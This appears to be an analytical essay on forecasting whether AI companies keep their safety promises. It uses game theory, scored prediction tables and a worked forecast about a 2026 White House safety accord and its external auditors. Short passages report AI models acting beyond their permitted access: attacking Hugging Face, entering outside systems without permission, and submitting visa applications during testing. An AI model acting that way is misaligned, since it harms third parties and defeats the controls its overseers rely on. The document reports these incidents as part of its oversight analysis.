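Incentive-based forecasters look at what a company will gain or lose by keeping a promise when it falls due, while intention-based forecasters look at what the company and its leaders say they will do. In February 2026, an incentive-based forecaster would have asked how much Anthropic stood to lose by defying the Pentagon, and an intention-based one would have read Dario Amodei's January essay calling for firm limits on military AI. The essay was the better guide in that case, but companies' statements have usually been poor guides.

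### Why a promise may not bind

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both men know he will have no reason to do so once he is free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something shameful, so the kidnapper can expose him if he talks.

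The commitment problem is that a promise to do something burdensome later is believable only if whoever makes it will still want to do it then, or will have no choice. AI companies get many of the benefits of a safety promise early, when it attracts staff and reassures legislators, but bear most of the burden later. A company that can rewrite its own framework has given nobody a way to hold it to its promise.

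Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. How much a listener can learn from them depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

Suppose a company knows how much it would sacrifice for safety on a scale from 0 to 10, and the public thinks every number is equally likely. The public wants to judge the company correctly, but the company wants to seem one point better than it is. It can't credibly report its exact number, because it would be tempted to exaggerate. It can credibly say "low", meaning 0 to 3, or "high", meaning 3 to 10. The public then guesses the middle of the range, 1.5 or 6.5. A company at exactly 3 would like people to take it for a 4, and both guesses miss that by 2.5, so it has no reason to prefer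 either word. Companies below 3 prefer "low" and companies above 3 prefer "high".

If the company wanted to seem at least 2.5 points better than it is, its statements would be uninformative. Vague language may therefore convey as much as a company credibly can when it faces no penalty for exaggerating, so it is not always evasion.

Reputation can make up for some of this, because a company deals with the same regulators, customers and recruits year after year. Suppose their trust is worth $100 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, losing that trust forever costs the company $1 billion in present value, while losing it for two years costs about $174 million. A chance to gain $500 million by breaking its word would therefore tempt the company only if it expected people to forgive it quickly. Reputation also restrains a company less if its leaders think the next model could decide the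 race, because their reputation in five years would then matter little.

### The incentive rule

A company keeps a promise when:

> cost of keeping it < (chance of detection × penalty) + what the company values for its own sake

Northlight, the invented company from the first section, has promised not to release a model until its filters pass a test. Fixing the filters will take eight weeks and cost $10 million a week in lost sales, or $80 million in all. If Northlight released the model anyway, there would be a 50% chance of outsiders finding out, which would cost it $120 million in customers, staff and fines, so the expected penalty is $60 million. Its leaders would also give up $50 million to avoid releasing an unsafe model, even if nobody found out. Together, these give Northlight $110 million worth of reasons to wait, which is more than the $80 million cost of the delay, so it keeps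 its promise.

Then a rival releases a comparable model without such filters. Northlight's customers start to leave, and each week of delay now costs $30 million, or $240 million over eight weeks. Northlight breaks its promise, and would do so even if detection were certain, because $120 million plus $50 million is only $170 million, less than the cost of the delay.

Northlight can also revise the promise openly. Everyone will know, but people punish an honest change less, so suppose the penalty is $40 million. Northlight's leaders value safety at $50 million, so the table adds that amount to the cost of both ways of not keeping the promise.

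| Northlight's choice | Cost if the rival holds back | Cost if the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | $80 million | $240 million |
| Break it and hope nobody notices | $110 million | $110 million |
| Revise it openly | $90 million | $90 million |

Northlight keeps the promise in the first case and revises it in the second. It never breaks the promise secretly, because revising is always cheaper. The record of real companies is similar. They revised ten of the nineteen coded promises, though the record may miss some secret breaches, which are the hardest to find.

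To turn the rule's yes-or-no answer into a probability, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the rival is to release first. If that chance is 60% and these figures are right, the promise has a 40% chance of surviving. In practice, the rival's release might weaken the company's incentive to keep its promise even more than the table shows, because critics may blame a company less for doing what others already do, and a delay prevents less harm once a similar model is on the market.

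### When words carry information

Stated intentions are more informative when an insincere company would lose too much by stating them. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can show employers that a graduate is able, even if the graduate learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees harder to earn.

Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, partly because of its AI principles, which was a weak signal of this kind. The signal became outdated a little over six years later, when Google dropped its principle against AI weapons.

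A leader's known values are useful evidence if the leader has acted on them before and will still be in charge when the promise falls due. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, could recall only one exception to his rule that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". The exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. According to Yudkowsky, Hassabis kept his side of the agreement, but Google did not keep its promises about the board. Hassabis's sincerity was therefore little help in predicting what DeepMind's new owner would do.

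Staff who joined because of a promise may leave if the company drops it, which gives the company a reason to keep it. Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the Responsible Scaling Policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people worried about safety, but he thinks an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI played a bigger one. But by 2026, Habryka says, the senior employees who had given him these assurances were worth at least tens of millions of dollars, so they also had a lot to gain from the company's success.

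Thomas also revealed that many Anthropic staff could see preliminary discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, about thirteen months before the company published it. Anthropic issued two other versions in the meantime, and both kept the promise to pause. Outsiders who relied on the published text were therefore relying on an intention that the company was already reconsidering.

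Psychologists have measured how well intentions predict what individuals do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's meta-analysis, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), pooled 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened some randomly chosen people's intention to do something, such as exercise, and then measured whether they did it. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, a random treated person would have a stronger intention than a random untreated person about 68% of the time (50% would mean no effect), but would do more of the intended behavior only about 60% of the time.

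These results transfer poorly to companies, and dividing 0.36 by 0.66 does not show that companies carry out 55% of what they intend. The people in the experiments had little reason to mislead the researchers, while a company's safety promise is partly advertising. Someone who intends to exercise also makes the final decision, whereas the people behind a company's promise may be overruled or leave, as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Competitors can also make a safety promise much more expensive to keep just as it comes due, which doesn't happen with exercise. At most, the results suggest that even a company's sincere intentions will often lead to less than people expect.

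### Predictions on record

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (July 29, 2024) that responsible scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power must justify enormous spending and so will not support a company that puts safety ahead of profit. One of their examples was the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in 2023, when Microsoft nearly took most of the company's staff and computing power within hours.

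A reader replied that such policies are harder to drop than this suggests, because a company that drops one looks hypocritical, its own teams and procedures make the change difficult, and it may face lawsuits from investors or customers who relied on the promise.

Gallagher treats Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment as confirmation of the prediction. The decision fits, but Hermle and Leicht gave no date or probability, and they could have described any surviving policy as not yet inconvenient. A commenter on Anthropic's LessWrong post about the policy was more specific, saying the company was unlikely to pause and wait for its safeguards to be good enough, at least if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. The commenter also did not expect OpenAI to keep to the spirit of its own framework.

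Early defenders were more hopeful, though some only slightly. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if the company could not put safeguards in place quickly enough, but that such policies were no substitute for regulation. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was more optimistic, calling the policy's conditions for pausing "very clear" and seeing a substantial chance that they would force a pause. After version 3.0, he still defended his reading of the old text but accepted that people should have less confidence in the theory behind such policies.

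Part of the difficulty is writing questions that would test these views. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts* describes how vague wording in companies' safety frameworks complicated an attempt to ask whether they would renege on them. Anthropic, for example, had promised to make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely" without defining the word. The post proposes counting a company as reneging if it formally weakens a specific commitment, or if credible evidence shows that it failed to carry one out, with doubtful cases decided in the company's favor. By that definition, Anthropic reneged in February 2026, regardless of how good its reasons were.

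Prediction sites have recorded probabilities for related questions. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024) asked about a halt to every training run above a certain size. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked about a shared promise by labs to limit what their AI could do. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* had only three traders. Habryka's question about Anthropic's 2023 security commitments has the longest record. Its probability on Manifold was 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October.

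| Question | Probability of yes | Apparent outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 security commitments cause a pause of a month | 35% early on, then 21%, then 11% | No | 0.12, 0.04, 0.01 |
| One of three companies pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5% | No | Under 0.001 |
| Three leading companies jointly promise to limit capabilities before 2026 | 10% | Open to dispute | 0.01 or 0.81 |
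| A major technology company pauses or limits AI work for safety before 2027 | 25% in May 2026 | Yes | 0.56 |

The probability may have fallen from 21% to 11% because the most obvious occasion for a pause had passed, rather than because traders had lost faith in Anthropic. The security commitments applied to ASL-3 models, and Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved yes on May 23, 2025, the day after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place without announcing a pause.

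The Seoul commitments might count as a joint promise, so the question could resolve either way if judged by its title alone.

Low probabilities of a pause scored very well until the end of 2025 and badly in 2026. The last question in the table counts a halt in training specific models if the company is large enough and gives safety as its main reason, and Anthropic's November delay appears to meet those criteria. A forecaster who had learned from earlier years that AI companies never pause would have been wrong. But the earlier Metaculus question would probably still have resolved no in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused only part of their training.

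### Scoring the two methods

The coded promises allow a rough comparison, using two deliberately simple rules:

- **Intentions.** Every promise gets a probability of 0.8, because the company said it would keep it.
- **Incentives.** A promise gets 0.8 if its cost is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 0.2 if it is high.

The cases, cost codes and probabilities in this illustration were all chosen after the outcomes were known, so the scores can't show that either method would have worked in advance.

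Eighteen of the nineteen single-company promises can be scored; the exception is Google's Deep Think update, which has no clear answer. xAI's late framework counts as not kept and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as kept, so four of the eighteen promises were kept.

The incentive rule was more accurate than the intention rule, with an average error of 0.22 compared with 0.51. Under the incentive rule, the nine high-cost promises, two of which were kept, add 2 × 0.64 + 7 × 0.04 = 1.56 to the total error. The seven medium-cost promises add 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 whether or not they were kept. The two low-cost promises, one of which was kept, add 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. The average is therefore 3.99 / 18 = 0.22. Under the intention rule, the average is (4 × 0.04 + 14 × 0.64) / 18 = 0.51.

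Several outcomes are debatable, so the table also gives a strict count, in which doubtful successes count as failures, and a generous one, in which doubtful revisions and reinterpretations count as kept. The last column adds the 20 easy, unreported promises imagined in the previous section.

| Forecast | Main count (4 of 18 kept) | Strict (1 of 18) | Generous (7 of 18) | 20 easy promises added (24 of 38) |
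|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Incentives | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasts from incentives scored better than forecasts from stated intentions in every column. But on the eighteen real cases, giving every promise a 0.2 chance of being kept, regardless of its cost, would have beaten both. Giving every promise 0.44, the bottom of the range from other industries, would have tied with the incentive rule. The rule did well on these cases mainly because it gave lower probabilities than the companies' own statements implied, since cost did little to separate the promises they kept from the ones they didn't.

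A forecaster who distrusts every promise does much worse once promises that are easy to keep are included, while one who predicts from incentives does better. The case for studying incentives rather than distrusting everyone therefore depends heavily on these easy promises, which nobody has counted.

A more careful intention-based forecaster might give 0.8 only to promises with visible backing. Four of the eighteen stand out:

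- Google's weapons principle, which it cited when it gave up a large contract
- OpenAI's pledge of computing power, with two senior researchers in charge
- Anthropic's promise to pause, which its staff defended in public
- Anthropic's two military limits, which its chief executive had argued for in print

Only the military limits survived. The average score on these four is 0.49, hardly better than trusting every promise equally.

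### Where incentives misled

Three promises account for almost half of the incentive rule's total error. In one, xAI was late with a document that would have taken little effort to finish. The rule has no good way to predict this kind of failure, because it assumes that a company does whatever is easy and in its interest. The other two, OpenAI's rule on developing Critical models and Anthropic's limits on military use, were hard to keep, but the companies kept them, at least on the main count.

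The military limits are harder to explain. Before Anthropic refused, its possible losses ranged from modest to fatal. It depended on data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under Pete Hegseth's order as first announced, any of them that were military contractors would have had to stop dealing with Anthropic, which could have lost the computing power it needed to compete. If the order covered only work for the Pentagon, as Anthropic argued, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* estimated that the company would lose government contracts worth about 5% of its business and perhaps another 5% from contractors.

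Traders soon settled on the milder view. After the designation, Anthropic's predicted value at its stock market launch fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Claude rose from about 120th in the App Store in January to first place. A forecaster could have said afterwards that refusing was simply good business.

Hardly anyone could have been confident of that beforehand, and some of the reassurance was premature. The same post reported that traders gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court, but one of the two designations has survived so far.

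Polymarket's question on a new deal, *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?*, was also of limited help. It resolved no for April 30, 2026, which could mean that Anthropic held firm or that the Pentagon refused to sign. A yes would also have been ambiguous, because a deal could have preserved both limits. A question about the limits themselves would have been more useful.

### A story for every outcome

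The main objection to incentive-based forecasting is that someone can usually find an incentive to explain whatever happened. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, publicity and staff loyalty can explain why Anthropic refused, but the billions in threatened revenue would have explained why it gave in if it had.

The Northlight model has the same problem, because nobody can observe how much a company values safety for its own sake. If Northlight kept its promise after the rival's release, an analyst could raise the estimate of that value from $50 million to $250 million and claim that the model had been right. Intentions are no easier to verify, because when a company breaks a promise, people can always say that it never meant to keep it.

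The best defence is to write down the figures and the forecast before the outcome, and to base the unobservable part on what the company has already given up. Yudkowsky's version of the incentive argument is harder to test. He asks people to judge his cynicism only by how things "end up", and to ignore early signs of hope and promises that have not come due. This is fair, since a cynic would otherwise lose points whenever a company announced good intentions. But without a closing date, the cynic can never be proved wrong, because a company that has kept its promise for five years may still break it in the sixth.

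Mowshowitz took a bigger risk by writing in April 2026 that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. The six-week delay in November was the first serious test, but he had not defined "extended" or put a figure on the cost, so his supporters and critics could reasonably disagree about whether he had been wrong.

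A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's LessWrong post argued that "I told you so" is credible only with a link to the original prediction, and cited Mowshowitz's bets on "no" in Habryka's market. A bet is better evidence than a remembered opinion because its date and price are recorded.

### Combining the two

Averaging the two forecasts is a poor way to combine them because it gives half the weight to a statement that every company makes. It would have scored 0.31 on the eighteen promises, worse than forecasting from incentives alone.

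A better approach is to start with the incentive-based forecast and ask how much more likely a statement or action would be if the company were going to keep its promise. Suppose a high-cost promise starts at 0.2. If 90% of companies that will keep such a promise publicly reaffirm it, but so do 75% of those that won't, a reaffirmation raises the forecast only slightly:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.23

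Suppose the company turns down a large contract or lets outside evaluators publish without its approval. If 60% of companies that will keep the promise would do this, but only 15% of those that won't, the probability that the company will keep its promise rises from 0.2 to 0.5. These percentages are guesses, but writing them down makes the forecaster consider how easily an insincere company could have done the same thing.

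Intentions also matter more for some promises than for others. If Northlight's leaders cared nothing for safety, the company would accept a delay costing up to $40 million, the penalty for revising the promise openly. Their concern for safety raises that limit to $90 million. When delay costs $10 million a week, Northlight would therefore wait up to nine weeks instead of four. After the rival's release, when delay costs $30 million a week, it would wait up to three weeks instead of just over one. So a forecaster who learns that the leaders are sincere should become more confident that Northlight will keep a promise that requires a few weeks' delay, but hardly more confident that it will keep one that requires a year's delay.

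Mowshowitz sees more hope in a company taking a particular stand now than in a promise to take one later. The theory supports him, because a company that acts now accepts a loss it could have avoided, while one that promises to act later postpones the loss. Even after a company has taken a stand, the forecast should change if a rival's next release means the company would lose more by maintaining it.

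## A worked forecast: the September 2026 White House commitment

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page safety pledge at the White House. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The pledge's first deadlines fall on December 31, so forecasters can still record probabilities before anyone knows the outcome.

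### The four points

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
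2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text leaves room for legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

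None of the four points sets a capability threshold or commits a company to stop work, so the accord requires less than the Seoul commitments did in 2024. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the points requires anyone to publish the findings. A company could therefore comply fully without the public learning whether its controls work.

### How it came about

The clause about hacking followed a series of accidents. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. Mascellino adds that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

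In July, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei each published a plan for regulation that included independent testing, though they disagreed about Washington's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). On August 4, the White House discussed frontier models with most of the future signatories. It kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

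Legal pressure was also growing. On the day of the signing, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and a nonprofit sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. A public pledge was an easy way for the companies to answer such criticism, and Trump could point to it instead of the new federal rules he opposed.

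### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Duball points out that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Trump announced it on October 4 and placed it under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A State Department spokesman said the task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It formally adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

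The task force's membership gives the companies some reason to take it seriously. The FTC is already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic over military use. The accord still isn't enforceable, but a company that ignored it would disappoint officials who can cause it trouble in other ways.

Defenders see the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters, "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

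Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026) more sardonically summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Professional auditors have a narrower complaint. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by an auditor, also calls for rules for the profession, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but her concern is reasonable, because a company that chooses its own auditor, with no standard for the work, can choose an undemanding one. In the chemical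 industry, mandatory outside certification had no significant effect on accidents.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On December 3 the task force met the companies, and the White House announced some dates. The table draws on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The statement names SpaceX as the signatory because SpaceX now owns xAI.

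| Date | What each company agreed to | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Only what the company reports |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The published roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only what the company reports |
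| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Very little, since a company can aim and miss |

Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft". The dates make the accord easier to judge, but Stan notes that none of them requires an auditor to finish anything, so a company could sign a contract on December 31 and meet the deadline without an audit ever taking place.

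### What the companies have done

Since signing, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The terms below come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | Mid-November |
| Who | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
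| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison is generous because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't send its examiners home. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

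The right to redact could matter as much as the right to publish, as Anthropic's heavy cuts to METR's October assessment showed.

The accord probably did not cause Anthropic's arrangement. METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and the company's policy had provided for some outside review since February. Sixteen days is also very little time to negotiate such access. OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Its agreements came about seven weeks after the signing, but Altman had backed independent testing in July, and the Hugging Face attack gave the company its own reasons to invite outsiders.

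Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not seem to have named an auditor under the accord by early December. None of the six companies seems to have announced a new board committee to oversee it. OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee in 2024, which may qualify. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board.

The accord's clearest effect so far is therefore the set of dates agreed on December 3. Some signatories have meanwhile made further promises. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on December 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Signing those principles does not fulfill any part of the accord.

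### How the forecasts work

The four forecasts below, dated December 6, 2026, demonstrate a method. The base rates come from earlier cases, but the adjustments are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

A forecast that needs several adjustments is easiest to work out in odds, which are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 0.6 is odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If a fact is twice as likely to be true of companies that will act as of companies that won't, it doubles the odds, to 3. The new probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, or 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

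### Will all six companies name an auditor?

> By January 31, 2027, will all six signatories have publicly named an outside auditor or evaluator that is assessing their safety controls? Evaluators announced before December 2026 count if they are still doing this work.

A good starting point is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which 60% of signatories kept at least eventually. It was also cheap and voluntary, so cost and legal force need no further adjustment. For each of the four companies that have not named anyone:

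| Reason | Multiply odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate from Seoul | | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| American companies did better there (9 of 11) | 3 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| The companies have only four weeks to hire | 1/2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Senior officials set the date in person | 1.5 | 3.38 | 0.77 |
| Nothing requires a company to give the name | 1/3 | 1.13 | 0.53 |

The last adjustment is large because signatories of the 2024 elections accord were much more willing to answer a senator than to post a public update. So a typical company has a 77% chance of hiring an auditor on time but a 53% chance of naming one.

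Anthropic and OpenAI get 0.95 each, since the main doubt is whether their evaluators' work counts as assessing controls. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all six qualify is 0.95² × 0.53⁴ = 0.07. If the other four act alike, it is 0.95² × 0.53 = 0.48. The forecast is 0.2, between these two figures, because the companies will probably watch one another and the White House may publish a list, but the answer is no if even one company stays quiet.

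### Will the public see an audit?

> By December 31, 2027, will an outside auditor or evaluator have published a report on whether the company's safety controls work, or will the company have published the auditor's main conclusions in the auditor's own words? Tests of a model's abilities alone do not count.

The answer is likely to differ between companies, so it helps to forecast Google and Anthropic separately. The range from other industries for a promised outside audit was 0.44 to 0.61. The forecast for Google starts at 0.44 because Google has announced no plans for such an audit.

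| Google | Multiply odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Google has not promised to publish an audit | 1/3 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Critical findings could help people suing it | 3/4 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Rivals already let evaluators publish | 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Competition raises this forecast, although it usually makes safety promises harder to keep. Publishing an audit doesn't delay a model, and Google may not want to look more secretive than Anthropic and OpenAI.

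Anthropic starts at a probability of 0.61, or odds of 1.56, because it already had plans for outside review. METR's freedom to publish multiplies the odds by 4. But METR has so far written mostly about how dangerous Anthropic's models are and how much they speed up research. It might never issue a verdict on the controls, and that possibility halves the odds. The final odds are 1.56 × 4 × 1/2 = 3.1, or a probability of 0.76.

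### Will Anthropic keep its evaluators' terms?

> On December 31, 2027, will Anthropic still give at least one outside evaluator employee-like access, and will Anthropic still have no power to veto that evaluator's reports and no wider right to redact them than it announced in October 2026? If a law requires at least this much and Anthropic complies, the answer is also yes.

The question is whether the commitment will be revised. Of the nineteen promises coded earlier, 32% were neither revised nor reinterpreted. Adding the 40 imagined quiet successes raises that to 78%. The midpoint is 55%, though it depends on the invented figure of 40.

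| Reason | Multiply odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| METR would notice a change and could disclose it | 1.5 | 1.83 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI has made a similar arrangement | 1.25 | 2.29 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic made four of the ten coded revisions | 0.6 | 1.38 | 0.58 |

The third adjustment may be too harsh, since Anthropic also has more rules to revise. Leaving it out would put the forecast at 0.70.

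If the terms do weaken, it will most likely be through a broader reading of "narrow" redactions. Outsiders would depend on METR to report that reinterpretation.

### Will an audit delay a model?

> By December 31, 2027, will any of the six companies publicly state that it delayed the release of a frontier model by at least 30 days because of a finding by an outside auditor or evaluator?

No past case offers a direct base rate for this, but the forecast can be split into three steps:

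- **An evaluator finds a serious fault before a release.** With six companies and more than a year, this has perhaps a 0.7 chance.
- **The company delays the release by at least 30 days.** High-cost promises started at 0.2 in the incentive-based forecast, which is odds of 0.25. OpenAI held back Astra for almost four weeks and Anthropic put off a training run for at least six, so the odds double to 0.5, a probability of 0.33.
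- **The company says publicly that the finding caused the delay.** A company might fix the fault quietly or take the credit itself, so this gets 0.4.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.09. If the question resolves no, that would not show that anyone had broken the accord, because it requires companies to fix problems but not to wait until they have done so. If it resolves yes, that would be strong evidence that outside evaluators can change a costly decision.

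### What would change the numbers

| Forecast | Probability | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six name an auditor by January 31 | 0.2 | A White House list of auditors | One company says its auditor is confidential |
| Outside audit of Google's controls made public | 0.23 | An auditor's contract that allows publication | A roadmap that mentions reports only to the board |
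| Outside audit of Anthropic's controls made public | 0.76 | METR announces a review of the controls | Heavy redactions in METR's next report |
| Anthropic keeps its evaluators' terms | 0.58 | A similar duty in federal law | METR staff leave without being replaced |
| An audit delays a release by 30 days | 0.09 | An evaluator publishes a serious finding before a release | A company releases a model despite such a finding |

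The roadmaps due on December 31 should be the first useful evidence, because the companies have agreed to announce them. A forecaster should also note what they omit. If Google's roadmap included a date for a published audit, that would remove the main reason for doubt, and the multiplier of 1/3 would no longer apply. Google's odds would then be 0.79 × 3/4 × 1.5 = 0.88, and its probability would rise from 0.23 to 0.47.
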